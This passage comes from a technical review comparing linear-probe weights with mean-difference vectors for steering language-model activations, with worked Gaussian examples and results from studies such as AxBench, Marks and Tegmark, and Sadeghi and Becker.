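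This is the density-chasm problem again. It arises because the log loss hardly changes once the scores are large. A positive example adds 0.000045 to the loss if its score is 10, and practically nothing if its score is 20. Over 2,400 examples the total difference is about 0.11, less than the 0.69 added by a single example with a probability of one half. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the same effect with a loss curve that flattens around its minimum as the two distributions move apart.

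Rhodes and colleagues found that estimates typically became unreliable once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classes exceeded about 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For two Gaussians with the same covariance whose scores are D standard deviations apart, the divergence is D²/2, so 20 nats corresponds to D = 6.3 and a best possible accuracy of 99.9%. By this threshold, the problem would affect only the concepts that are easiest to classify. Gao and colleagues' probes reached about 99% accuracy on statements about cities, which corresponds to roughly 11 nats, and stayed below 80% on hate speech.

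As a remedy, Rhodes and colleagues propose building a chain of intermediate datasets by gradually mixing samples from the two classes. They train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, which is harder to tell apart than the original classes, and multiply the estimated density ratios. In the bell-curve problem, this did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. If every classifier in the chain is linear, the log ratios add up to another linear function, whose gradient is the sum of the weight vectors. The chain can therefore improve the estimate of a fixed direction, but the direction would vary from point to point only if the chain included nonlinear classifiers.

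### Checking a particular probe

The simplest check is whether the training classes are linearly separable, which a standard linear program can detect. If they are, the penalty or the stopping time determines the length of θ, and the researcher should vary both to see how far the direction moves.

Calibration on held-out data tests the estimated probabilities. Among examples to which the probe gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% should be positive. Poor calibration means the estimated ratios are wrong, but the direction may still be right, because the error may be only in the length of the weights, which doesn't affect a unit steering vector. A well-calibrated probe can also have the wrong direction. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, a probe that ignores the second number and gives the score 2a₁ − 2 is perfectly calibrated, but its direction is 39 degrees from the true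 gradient.

Held-out log loss can distinguish these two probes, since it is about 0.36 for the one that ignores the second number and 0.12 for the ideal one. But nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for real activations, so there it can only rank the probes a researcher has tried. Soudry and colleagues advise watching validation error instead of validation loss when deciding how long to train. In an image classifier they trained, the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Their advice is sensible for classification, but the rising loss matters if the score is to be read as a log-density ratio.

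How the data is split also matters. On CounterFact, a set of true and false factual statements, Gao and colleagues' probe beat xRFM by 1.94 percentage points under random splits. When they kept all statements about the same subject in the same part of the data, the lead shrank to 0.01 points.

To check stability, it is best to train two probes on disjoint halves of the data. A low cosine between their weights is enough to reject both as precise estimates of the gradient. A high cosine is less informative because the probes share a penalty, units and a restriction to a linear score, so any error from these affects both weight vectors. In the example with two correlated numbers, mean differences from two large samples would agree almost perfectly, but both would be 39 degrees off.

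All these checks use activations from the same source as the training set. Steering moves activations along θ, possibly into regions where the researcher has no labelled examples. Held-out loss and agreement between probes cannot test the estimated ratio in those regions.

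## Is the gradient of the log-density ratio the best direction to steer in?

If the log-density ratio h were estimated perfectly, without error from penalties or small samples, its gradient would be the direction in which h rises fastest per unit of distance. That direction depends on how distance is measured, and raising h may not be the best way to change what the model writes. In most experiments so far, steering with the mean difference Δμ has worked better than steering with the probe's weights.

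### How the steepest direction depends on distance

The gradient is the steepest direction only if step size is measured by Euclidean length. In the earlier example with two numbers whose correlation within each class is 0.8, Δμ = (2, 0) and θ ≈ (5.56, −4.44). A step of length one raises h by 7.11 along θ but by only 5.56 along Δμ.

But these two steps aren't equally unusual. Within a class, the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so activations have a standard deviation of 1.34 along the diagonal (1, 1) but only 0.45 along (1, −1). θ is only about 6 degrees from (1, −1), so a step along it quickly takes an activation outside its class's normal range.

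Mahalanobis distance, which scales each step by the within-class covariance, takes this into account. It gives a step v the length

√(v·Σ⁻¹v)

A step of ordinary length 1 has scaled length 2.22 along θ and 1.67 along Δμ. Per unit of scaled length, h rises by 3.20 along θ and 3.33 along Δμ, so Δμ is the steepest direction by this measure.

For any two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance Σ, the direction in which the log-density ratio h increases fastest depends on how we measure distance. If the length of a step v is √(v·Mv) for some matrix M, that direction is M⁻¹θ, where θ is the gradient of h. With ordinary distance, M is the identity and the direction is θ = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means. With distance scaled by the covariance, M is Σ⁻¹ and the direction is Σθ = Δμ. The log-density-ratio reading is therefore compatible with steering along either vector.

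Ordinary distance, the usual default, depends on arbitrary units. A probe weight is a change in log-odds per unit of activation, whereas a steering vector has to be an amount of activation. Suppose a network stored the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, making its values ten times as large, and the next layer corrected for this. The network's outputs would be the same, but the probe's weights would become (5.56, −0.44). Adding that vector would shift the activation by (5.56, −0.04) in the original units, which is less than one degree from Δμ, compared with 39 degrees before the rescaling. The mean difference doesn't have this problem, because it is a difference between activations and rescales with them.

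### Reading a signal and producing it

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), writing about brain imaging, distinguished between the filter used to extract a signal and the pattern the signal produces in the data. Suppose one microphone picks up a person's voice and the hum of a fan, and another picks up only the hum. The best filter for the voice subtracts the second recording from the first, so it gives the second microphone a large negative weight even though the voice never reaches it. The voice's pattern is a change in the first recording alone. To fake the voice, one would add the pattern, because adding the filter would also change the second recording, which a real voice doesn't affect.

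Multiplying a filter by the covariance of all the data, with both classes pooled, converts it into a pattern. In the two-number example with equal classes, this covariance is [2, 0.8; 0.8, 1], and multiplying it by θ gives (7.56, 0), which is parallel to Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker derive the general result that the pattern for Σ⁻¹Δμ is always a positive multiple of Δμ. Brain researchers routinely use this conversion. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, which predicts people's age from brain connectivity, warns that biological readings of the raw weights can be "severely misleading" and applies Haufe's conversion before interpreting them.

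Marks and Tegmark (2023) made a similar argument about language models in *The Geometry of Truth*. In their example, truth shifts activations along one direction, and an unrelated feature, equally common in true and false statements, shifts them along another that is not perpendicular to the first. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. The mean difference points along the truth direction, because the unrelated feature shifts both means equally.

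The two-number example fits this story if truth moves activations along (1, 0) and the unrelated feature moves them along (1, 1). The probe's weights are then

θ = 10·(1, 0) − 4.44·(1, 1)

Steering with θ therefore adds truth and removes some of the unrelated feature. Removing that feature helps a classifier, but in steering it is a side effect. The argument relies on the unrelated feature being equally common in both classes. For example, if true statements also tended to be longer, Δμ would include the effect of length, and neither Δμ nor θ would be a pure truth direction.

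Sadeghi and Becker saw a practical sign of the difference when they transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted between the models' activations on neutral text. A push in model A transfers to model B through the map from A to B, while a probe transfers through the transpose of the map from B to A, because it must score B's activations after they are mapped into A's space. When they steered with mean differences transferred each way, the rule for pushes gave the stronger effect in all 12 combinations of model pair and concept. The gap was especially large for Gemma's mean differences. They steered two other models 62 to 81% as strongly as those models' own mean differences when transferred as pushes, but had almost no effect when transferred as probes.

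### Early comparisons

The first comparisons tested only two vectors, the mean difference and the probe's weights. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, the mean difference steered better. But the method scales each push by the standard deviation along its direction, so a direction with little variation gets a shorter push at the same α.

Marks and Tegmark ran a more direct causal test. They showed LLaMA-2 models two labelled examples, then asked whether a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" was true or false. They added a steering vector to the activations around the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured how far the model's answer moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse.

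When the vectors were computed from statements about cities and their negations, the probe's weights scored 0.33 on false statements and 0.52 on true ones in the 13B model, while the mean difference scored 0.85 and 0.97. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with about equal accuracy. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduces the mean-difference result with scores of 0.88 and 0.98.

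The mean difference had a much smaller advantage over the probe's weights in the 70B model than in the 13B model. Across five training sets and both kinds of statement, it did better in all ten comparisons in the 13B model and in seven of ten in the 70B model. For the city statements and their negations, the probe's weights scored 1.00 on true statements in the 70B model, compared with 0.95 for the mean difference.

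Marks and Tegmark's scaling of the vectors also favours the mean difference. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give that statement the same score on the vector's own probe as the average true one. The mean-difference vector is then Δμ itself, while the logistic-regression vector is the projection of Δμ onto the direction of θ, whose length is |Δμ| times the cosine of the angle between them. The logistic-regression vector would be 22% shorter than Δμ in the two-number example and 70% shorter at a cosine of 0.3, so some of its weakness may come from its length and not its direction.

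One of their results suggests that a vector can steer well even if it detects badly. They computed the mean difference between nonfactual text ending in a likely word and nonfactual text ending in an unlikely one. As a truth probe, this vector did worse than chance on some datasets, but when used for steering in the 13B model, it scored 0.70 on false statements. True Spanish statements tend to be more probable than false ones, which may explain part of the steering result.

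*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested reflecting each activation across a plane perpendicular to the probe's weights instead of adding a vector. Again, the mean difference influenced the model's output more than the other directions did.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that covers 500 concepts at four layers of two Gemma 2 models. They trained each method on 144 examples per concept. A judge model gave each steered response a single score from 0 to 2, based on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. For each method and concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and reported the score on the other half.

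The detection metric was AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The linear probe reached 0.940 and the mean difference 0.942, which is not a significant difference. But the probe's average steering score was 0.098, compared with 0.239 for the mean difference, and the probe scored lower at all four layers. So equally good detectors can differ by more than a factor of two when used for steering. Both steered much less well than prompting the model, which scored 0.894.

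Choosing the strength separately for each method is fairer than applying a single rule to all of them. But the benchmark multiplies each strength in its list by the largest score any text gets along the direction. If activations vary little along the probe's direction, even the largest steering vectors tested for it may have been too small.

### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker dealt with the problem of strength by comparing directions at the same side effect. They also tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

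w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length one

I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction is close to that of a probe. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction approaches Δμ. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus Δμ itself.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, all instruction-tuned, each at a layer slightly before the middle. The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA and measured how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the best false one. The sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews. Each prompt contained the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the test measured the change in the log-odds of positive words, such as "great", against negative ones, such as "terrible".

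The side effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering, over 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They compared the directions' steering effects at strengths that produced the same small divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept. For small pushes, this divergence grows with the square of the strength, so its square root is another measure of distance, based on how a push changes the model's predictions instead of how activations vary.

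Detection was best near λ = τ for both concepts in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At Δμ, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best at λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to Δμ. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect of Δμ. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the texts for probing and steering were more closely matched.

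| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Effect at λ = τ, main texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

For truthfulness, the best probe was a weak steering direction in the main runs, and no direction clearly beat Δμ. The largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen.

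Sentiment was an exception. The best probe in each model steered about as well as Δμ, with 99 to 111% of its effect, and an intermediate direction chosen on one part of the data and tested on another steered 27 to 56% more strongly than Δμ. But the probe was fitted on the first 120 words of each review, while steering started from a much shorter prompt. When the probe was fitted on the steering prompt itself, its effect at λ = τ fell to 22–54% of Δμ's. The intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56 to 31% in Qwen. This is good evidence that the exception arose largely because the probe was fitted on different text from the steering prompt.

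The 130% figure for Gemma mostly reflects a weaker effect from the mean difference, Δμ, rather than a stronger one from the probe. Removing an instruction from the prompt so that it matched the texts cut the effect of Δμ from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. Even then, steering worked best at 3τ to 10τ and detection at 0.3τ to τ.

A simple model explains most of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour, so the effect is proportional to the push's length times its cosine with Δμ. The model correctly predicted where steering works best in all six cases, and its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. On this account, the probe's direction is weak mainly because most of the push does not lie along Δμ. At the probe end the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and with the side effect held fixed, the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as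 one along Δμ.

Scaling distance by the within-class covariance makes a step along a low-variance direction count as especially large. But in these models, steps of the same length changed the output on neutral text less toward the probe end. So Δμ is the better direction by covariance-scaled distance, as it was in the experiments, but this distance doesn't correctly describe the side effects of a push.

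Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best lay further toward Δμ than those that detected best, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ didn't steer at all. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments. The same ordering held when they rotated activations toward a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the chosen side effect. It also held when they varied the side effect from a quarter to four times its original value.

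Whether Δμ is the best choice is less certain. An intermediate direction clearly beat it for truthfulness at several other layers, including layers 16 and 18 of Llama. Sadeghi and Becker also tried a third concept, steering models to answer "I don't know" to trivia questions. In Llama, the probe end raised the share of such answers among uncertain errors by 32 percentage points, and Δμ raised it by 44. In Qwen and Gemma, the two were about equal.

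Sadeghi and Becker computed every direction from a formula and never tested a trained logistic probe, which is a serious limitation here. *AxBench* did test trained probes, but without holding the side effect fixed. The two studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and a logistic probe with a similar direction is unlikely to behave very differently. Still, the 21 to 64% range can't be applied directly to a logistic probe, because the probe's angle to Δμ depends on its penalty.

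### When the two directions agree

The choice between θ and Δμ matters little if they are nearly parallel. For classes with a shared covariance Σ, they are exactly parallel when Δμ lies along a principal axis of Σ, because multiplying Δμ by Σ⁻¹ then changes only its length. In the two-number example, if the means differed by (2, 2) instead of (2, 0), θ would be (1.11, 1.11), which is parallel to Δμ despite the correlation of 0.8.

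Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, prove a related result for refusal vectors computed from a model's own fine-tuning data. They assume that the activations of both classes together form a single elliptical cloud, and that a plane perpendicular to one of its principal axes separates the classes perfectly. Each side of the cloud is symmetric about that axis, so both class means lie on the axis and Δμ points along it. Moving along Δμ is therefore the shortest path to the boundary in Euclidean distance, and a linear probe that found this boundary would have weights along the same axis.

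These conditions are strict. Two well-separated clusters don't form one elliptical cloud, and a boundary could easily lie at an angle to the axes. Perfect separation also means no point has both densities above zero, so the log-density ratio is infinite everywhere and has no gradient. The proof therefore supports using the mean difference to cross a boundary, but not the log-density-ratio reading of the probe.

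Some trained probes come close to the direction of the mean difference, Δμ. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fitted logistic probes at every layer of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. For compassion, the average cosine with Δμ was 0.99 in Llama (about 8 degrees) and 0.98 in Qwen (about 11 degrees). For honesty, it was 0.94 (about 20 degrees) and 0.80 (about 37 degrees). These angles are much smaller than the 63 to 76 degrees at the probe end in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

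Herbster and colleagues attribute the low value to greater overlap between Qwen's honest and dishonest activations, which makes the boundary rotate to improve classification. That is plausible, but how they fitted the probes probably matters too. They used only 50 training scenarios per trait, a ridge penalty at a preset strength, and activations averaged over whole responses. A strong penalty keeps a probe close to Δμ, and averaging removes some of the within-class variation that would tilt the probe away from it. A high cosine may therefore reflect the fitting procedure more than the true log-density ratio.

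They also suggest that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes are hard to separate. This is reasonable for detection, but Sadeghi and Becker's results are a reason to doubt it for steering, because the extra rotation away from Δμ may improve the classifier while shortening the part of the push that changes behaviour. At a cosine of 0.94, the loss would be small, about 6% for a push of the same length if only the part along Δμ changes behaviour.

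### Raising the score and causing the behaviour

Adding a positive multiple of θ to an activation always raises the probe's score, because the score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries with θ as the weights. Whether the model then behaves differently depends on its later layers, which aren't used to fit the probe.

If m(a) measures the behaviour as a function of the activation a, for example as the gap in log-likelihood between a true and a false answer, then a small push v changes m by about g·v, where g is the gradient of m. The best direction among pushes of equal Euclidean length is therefore g. If we kept a model's first 14 layers and replaced the later ones, a fixed set of labelled texts would produce the same activations at layer 14, with the same densities, h, θ and Δμ. But g could be completely different, so even a perfect estimate of h can't determine the best steering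 direction.

This also applies to the mean difference. It may have a better record because it is a difference that actually occurs, on average, between the two kinds of text. The later layers have learned to respond to such differences, but they may never have received the particular combination of changes in θ. This explanation is reasonable, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a direction's probe coefficient, which is the change one would predict from a unit push, with an estimate of the push's effect based on the model's gradients. For the directions it selected, the estimated effect was only a few percent of the coefficient and could have the opposite sign. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth directions specific to one domain changed the model's behaviour the expected way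 by an average of 0.05. The direction that detected truth across all domains consistently changed it the opposite way, by an average of 0.07.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared probes with a direction trained to have a causal effect. They fitted linear regressions to predict a person's year of birth from Llama 2 7B's activations, using 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along it with the same component of another person's. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move toward the second person's. They also used Distributed Alignment Search to train a direction to produce this shift.

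The regression without a penalty fitted its data best, but its error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Its direction was 85 degrees from the causally trained one. A well-chosen ridge penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the causally trained direction's 6.4, and brought the regression's direction to within 26 degrees of it. Much larger penalties made steering worse again.

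Their analysis shows why the penalty matters. Along each principal axis of the activations, the fitted weight is

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, a tiny covariance with the target can give a huge weight to an axis with almost no variance. As λ grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of the activations' covariance with the target, which is proportional to Δμ when the target has only two values. The ridge penalty thus moves a regression probe from a direction that depends strongly on the covariance of the activations to the mean difference, a path similar to the one in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

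Sampling error accounts for some of the failure. The unpenalized probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out data, so a routine check would have caught the problem. Emneby and colleagues also used a small transformer trained on a three-state random process, because they could compute its correct output after an intervention exactly. They fit the probe to every sequence of up to eight symbols, which removed sampling error. The unpenalized probe predicted the hidden state almost perfectly, and predicted it well on held-out sequences in a separate check, but steering with it had almost no effect. However, over 90% of its squared weight lay on one axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is small enough to be rounding error, so this example may be weak evidence about larger models.

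The swap test also limits each push to the natural variation along the direction. In Llama, the standard deviation was about 0.14 along the unpenalized direction and 2.0 along the penalized one, so typical pushes along the former were roughly 14 times shorter. The test shows that the model doesn't rely on the unpenalized direction for ordinary differences between people, but not what would happen with a much longer vector, as in ordinary steering.

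Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its measured effect on the model's output rather than by accuracy. They show this only for regression probes with continuous targets, and they name logistic probes as a natural next step. Researchers could test this advice by steering with each direction from RAPTOR's sweep over penalties.

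## Why can a linear probe's direction not adapt to the activation?

A linear probe's score has the same gradient everywhere in activation space, so the probe gives the same steering direction for every activation. This loses nothing if the true log-density ratio is also linear. If the ratio is curved, the direction that raises it fastest depends on the starting activation, and a linear probe can give only a compromise between those directions, or sometimes no direction at all.

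### A constant gradient

A linear estimate has the form ĥ(a) = θ·a + c. Raising the first coordinate of the activation by ε changes the estimate by θ₁ε, whatever the activation's starting values. The same holds for every other coordinate, so the gradient is θ at every point.

Zhao and colleagues divide the steering move into small steps and recompute the gradient of their nonlinear classifier after each one. Recomputing has no effect with a linear probe, because the gradient direction is the same at every activation. If the probe's weight vector is θ = (3, 4), the unit direction is always (0.6, 0.8), so ten steps of length 1 move any activation by (6, 8), as does one step of length 10.

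Following the gradient of the probe's probability gives the same direction, θ, as following the gradient of its score. The gradient of sigmoid(θ·a + b) with respect to the activation a is p(1 − p)θ, where p is the probability at a. The factor p(1 − p) varies with a, but it is a positive number, so it changes only the gradient's length. Any other increasing function of the score also has a gradient in the direction of θ.

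### What a linear probe misses when the ratio is curved

If two Gaussian classes have different covariances, Σ+ and Σ−, the curved terms in the log-density ratio don't cancel, and the gradient is

∇h(a) = (Σ−⁻¹ − Σ+⁻¹)a + Σ+⁻¹μ+ − Σ−⁻¹μ−

For two Gaussian classes, the gradient of the log-density ratio is an affine function of the activation a, meaning a matrix times the activation plus a constant vector. If the classes have equal covariances, the matrix is zero and the gradient is the constant vector Σ⁻¹Δμ.

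Suppose an activation has two independent Gaussian coordinates, a₁ and a₂. a₁ has variance 1 in both classes, with a mean of 2 in the positive class and 0 in the negative class. a₂ has mean 0 in both classes, but its variance is 1 in the positive class and 4 in the negative class. The gradient of the log-density ratio is then (2, −0.75a₂). At a₂ = 2, one standard deviation above the negative class's mean, the gradient is (2, −1.5), and at a₂ = −2 it is (2, 1.5). These directions are about 74 degrees apart.

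With enough data, a linear probe would point along (1, 0), because both classes are symmetric in the second number. This direction is 37 degrees from the gradient at both points, so a small step along it raises the ratio only 80% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

Sometimes the probe finds no direction. Let the activation be a single number, with positive examples distributed as N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and negative examples as N(0, 9). Then

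h(a) = log 3 − 4a²/9

and the gradient is −8a/9. It is about −2.7 at a = 3 and 2.7 at a = −3, so activations on both sides have to move toward zero. The best linear slope is zero. With equal class sizes, the probe would give every activation a probability of one half, although a classifier based on the true ratio would be right 74% of the time.

The weights are zero here because the mean difference Δμ is also zero. Starting from zero weights, the log loss falls fastest along Δμ, so if the class means coincide, no small change in the weights improves the fit. The loss has no other minimum, so zero weights are best however much the classes differ in other ways. A finite sample would give a small slope of random sign, and scaling the steering vector to length one would turn this noise into a full-strength steering vector in an arbitrary direction.

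The slope can also vanish because a behaviour takes two forms. Suppose a model refuses requests either by declining outright or by changing the subject, and that these produce two equally large groups of positive activations, centered at 3 and −3. The negative activations are centered at 0, and each group has variance 1. The ratio is

h(a) = log cosh(3a) − 4.5

and its gradient is 3·tanh(3a). The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, so the gradient is close to 3 when a is above 1 and close to −3 when a is below −1. These are the slopes that two separate probes would find if each compared one group of refusals with the negatives. A single probe for both groups has slope zero, although the true ratio classifies 91% of examples correctly.

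A fixed direction could still work for the two kinds of refusal, but the probe can't provide it. A push of 3 to the right moves an activation at −0.5 to 2.5 and one at 0.5 to 3.5, both well inside the right-hand group. When the negative activations surround the positive ones, as with negatives from N(0, 9) and positives from N(0, 1), no fixed push works for both sides. The same push moves an activation at −3 to the center of the positive class, but moves one at 3 to 6, farther from that center.

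### Do directions vary between regions of activation space?

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such variation in layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to cluster the negative activations from a corrigibility dataset, then computed the mean difference between each cluster and its paired positive activations. These local directions lay well away from the overall mean difference and formed clusters of their own.

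The same analysis of three other behaviours (power-seeking, wealth-seeking and self-awareness) and four tones (humour, sadness, excitement and rudeness) generally gave clearer clusters for the behaviours than for the tones. The paper plots the cosines without listing their values, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with angles from other studies.

Clustering the negative activations can create different local directions even if the log-density ratio is exactly linear. For example, suppose two Gaussian classes have identity covariance and Δμ = (2, 0), their members are paired at random, and the negatives are split by the sign of their second coordinate. Negatives with a positive second coordinate average 0.8 there, while their paired positives average 0, so the local direction is (2, −0.8). In the other half it is (2, 0.8). These directions are 44 degrees apart, although the true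 gradient is (2, 0) everywhere. Real pairs share a question, which reduces this effect but probably doesn't remove it.

Answer letters may also contribute to the differences between local directions. The four behaviour datasets consist of two-choice questions, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations from such questions separate by whether the answer is A or B. If a cluster of negative activations contains mostly A answers, its positive partners are mostly B answers, so the local direction includes the shift from A to B. The local direction for a cluster of mostly B answers would include the opposite shift. Raval and colleagues shuffled the letters, which removes this shift from the overall mean difference but not from the local ones. The letter effect could also explain why the clusters were less clear for the tones, whose datasets use free text.

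The local directions are therefore weak evidence that the ratio is curved. A better test would cluster the pairs separately for each letter, using the activation at the end of the question, before the answer.

Raval and colleagues also measured the curvature of activation space. They trained variational autoencoders, which compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct it. For 500 random pairs of codes per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path, measured through the reconstructed activations, by the straight-line distance between the codes. Many ratios were far above 1, and the ratios differed between concepts. From this, the researchers conclude that the geometry is not flat.

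This ratio also depends on scale, so a decoder that multiplied every code by ten would give a ratio of 10 even in a flat space. And even if activations lie on a curved surface, h can still be linear, because its linearity doesn't restrict the shape of either class on its own.

### When pairs disagree about the direction

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun asked why a fixed vector works for some behaviours and fails for others. For each of 36 datasets of two-choice questions, he computed a mean-difference vector from 250 pairs and added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. He then measured how much steering changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers on 500 other questions per dataset. Steering moved this gap the wrong way in about a third of all cases, with rates from 3% to 50% across datasets.

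Steering worked better when the differences between individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were further apart along Δμ relative to their spread. Braun also divided the average length of the pair differences by the length of Δμ. This ratio is higher when the differences point in various directions, because they partly cancel in the mean. It was near 2 in the datasets that were easiest to steer and above 4 in the hardest.

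If all the pair differences in a dataset had the same length, a ratio of 2 would mean an average cosine of 0.5 with Δμ, and a ratio of 4 would mean an average cosine of 0.25. So even in the best datasets, a typical pair difference was roughly 60 degrees from the steering vector.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single linear direction approximates the behaviour poorly. That is plausible, but variation within each class also scatters the pair differences. If the pairs came independently from two Gaussian classes with identity covariance and means 2 apart, the ratio of lengths would be about 2 in 6 dimensions and about 4 in 30, although h is linear in both cases. An adaptive direction would help only if the activation being steered predicted which way its pair difference pointed, and Braun's measures don't test this. He also notes that his correlations don't establish a cause.

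One of his findings is only weak evidence for linear probes. The positive and negative activations barely overlapped along a logistic probe's weights, even in datasets that were hard to steer. He fitted each probe to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and checked the overlap on those same activations, which a hyperplane could separate under almost any labels.

Steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt had pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average and worked poorly on mostly the same datasets. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the behaviours rather than a poor choice of prompt. But all seven vectors were fixed, so the comparison doesn't test whether an adaptive direction would have done better. The model may also barely represent some of these behaviours at layer 13, in which case no direction there would work.

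### The case for nearly linear concepts

Despite these failures, a fixed direction can be enough for many concepts. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied questions with single-token answers. He applied the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers and recorded how often the correct answer ranked first. He also trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the activations before they reached the output layer.

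If even the network fails, Billa considers the concept absent at that layer, so no steering method can work. If only the network succeeds, the concept is present but in a form the output layer can't use directly, and he expects the mean difference to fail. If the output layer succeeds without help, he expects the mean difference to work.

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the output layer's best accuracy predicted the largest effect of steering with the mean difference, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 0.77, but it typically changed probabilities by less than 0.01 for concepts related to odd and even numbers.

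The concepts that Billa calls nonlinear do not necessarily have a curved log-density ratio. In Gemma 2 2B, the network recovered every answer to a set of geography questions, while the output layer alone recovered 28%. But a concept could lie along a single direction at a middle layer and still score zero on his linear test, because later layers have not yet turned it into a word. His results are better evidence that fixed directions often work than that adaptive directions are necessary when fixed ones fail.

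Comparing classifiers is a more direct test, because a nonlinear classifier should do better if the log-density ratio is strongly curved. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the linear probe and the nonlinear xRFM were almost equally accurate overall. The clearest exception was the dataset of statements about cities. Averaged over all layers, xRFM was 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate in each of the six models, but at the best layer the two were within half a point of each other. The concept may therefore be curved at some layers and nearly linear at others, and a researcher can choose which layer to steer. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) also found in *LiSeCo* that toxicity and sentiment were approximately linear in the three models they studied.

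But equal accuracy doesn't prove that the gradient is constant. In the earlier example, where the negative bell curve is twice as wide as the positive one, the gradient reverses at about 2.7, and the steering direction reverses with it. Yet the best possible classifier is right 77.3% of the time and the best single threshold 77.0%, because few examples lie far enough to the right for the difference to matter.

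### Setting the strength for each activation

A linear probe can still determine how far to move each activation. A step of length T along θ raises the score by T·|θ|, so reaching a target probability p from a score z takes a step of

T = (log(p/(1 − p)) − z) / |θ|

For a target probability of 0.9, the required score is log 9, or about 2.20. If the activation's score is −1 and |θ| is 2, the step is (2.20 + 1)/2 = 1.60. An activation with a score of 1 would move only 0.60, and one that already scores above 2.20 would not move. Gao and colleagues take this rule from GCAV, an earlier steering method. The rule addresses the complaint that contrastive activation addition doesn't account for how much the model already shows the behaviour.

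The step also depends on the length of the probe's weights. If a stronger ridge penalty halved both the weights and the intercept, the score of −1 would become −0.5 and the step would grow from 1.60 to 2.70. Setting the strength separately for each activation therefore requires a better-calibrated probe than using a fixed strength.

Cheng and Amo Alonso arrive at the same kind of rule through control theory. At each layer, they train a linear probe to reproduce the scores of a separate text classifier, for toxicity on a dataset of 30,000 comments. The user chooses an allowed range for the probability. If the activation falls outside the range, LiSeCo adds the shortest vector v that brings it back to the nearest limit p:

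v = ((log(p/(1 − p)) − θ·a) / |θ|²) · θ

The formula has no intercept because Cheng and Amo Alonso's probe has none. The shortest vector v is always a multiple of θ, since any part perpendicular to θ would add length without changing the score. Its direction is therefore θ when the score is too low and −θ when it is too high. Cheng and Amo Alonso write that both the size and the direction of v depend on the activation, but only the sign of the direction does.

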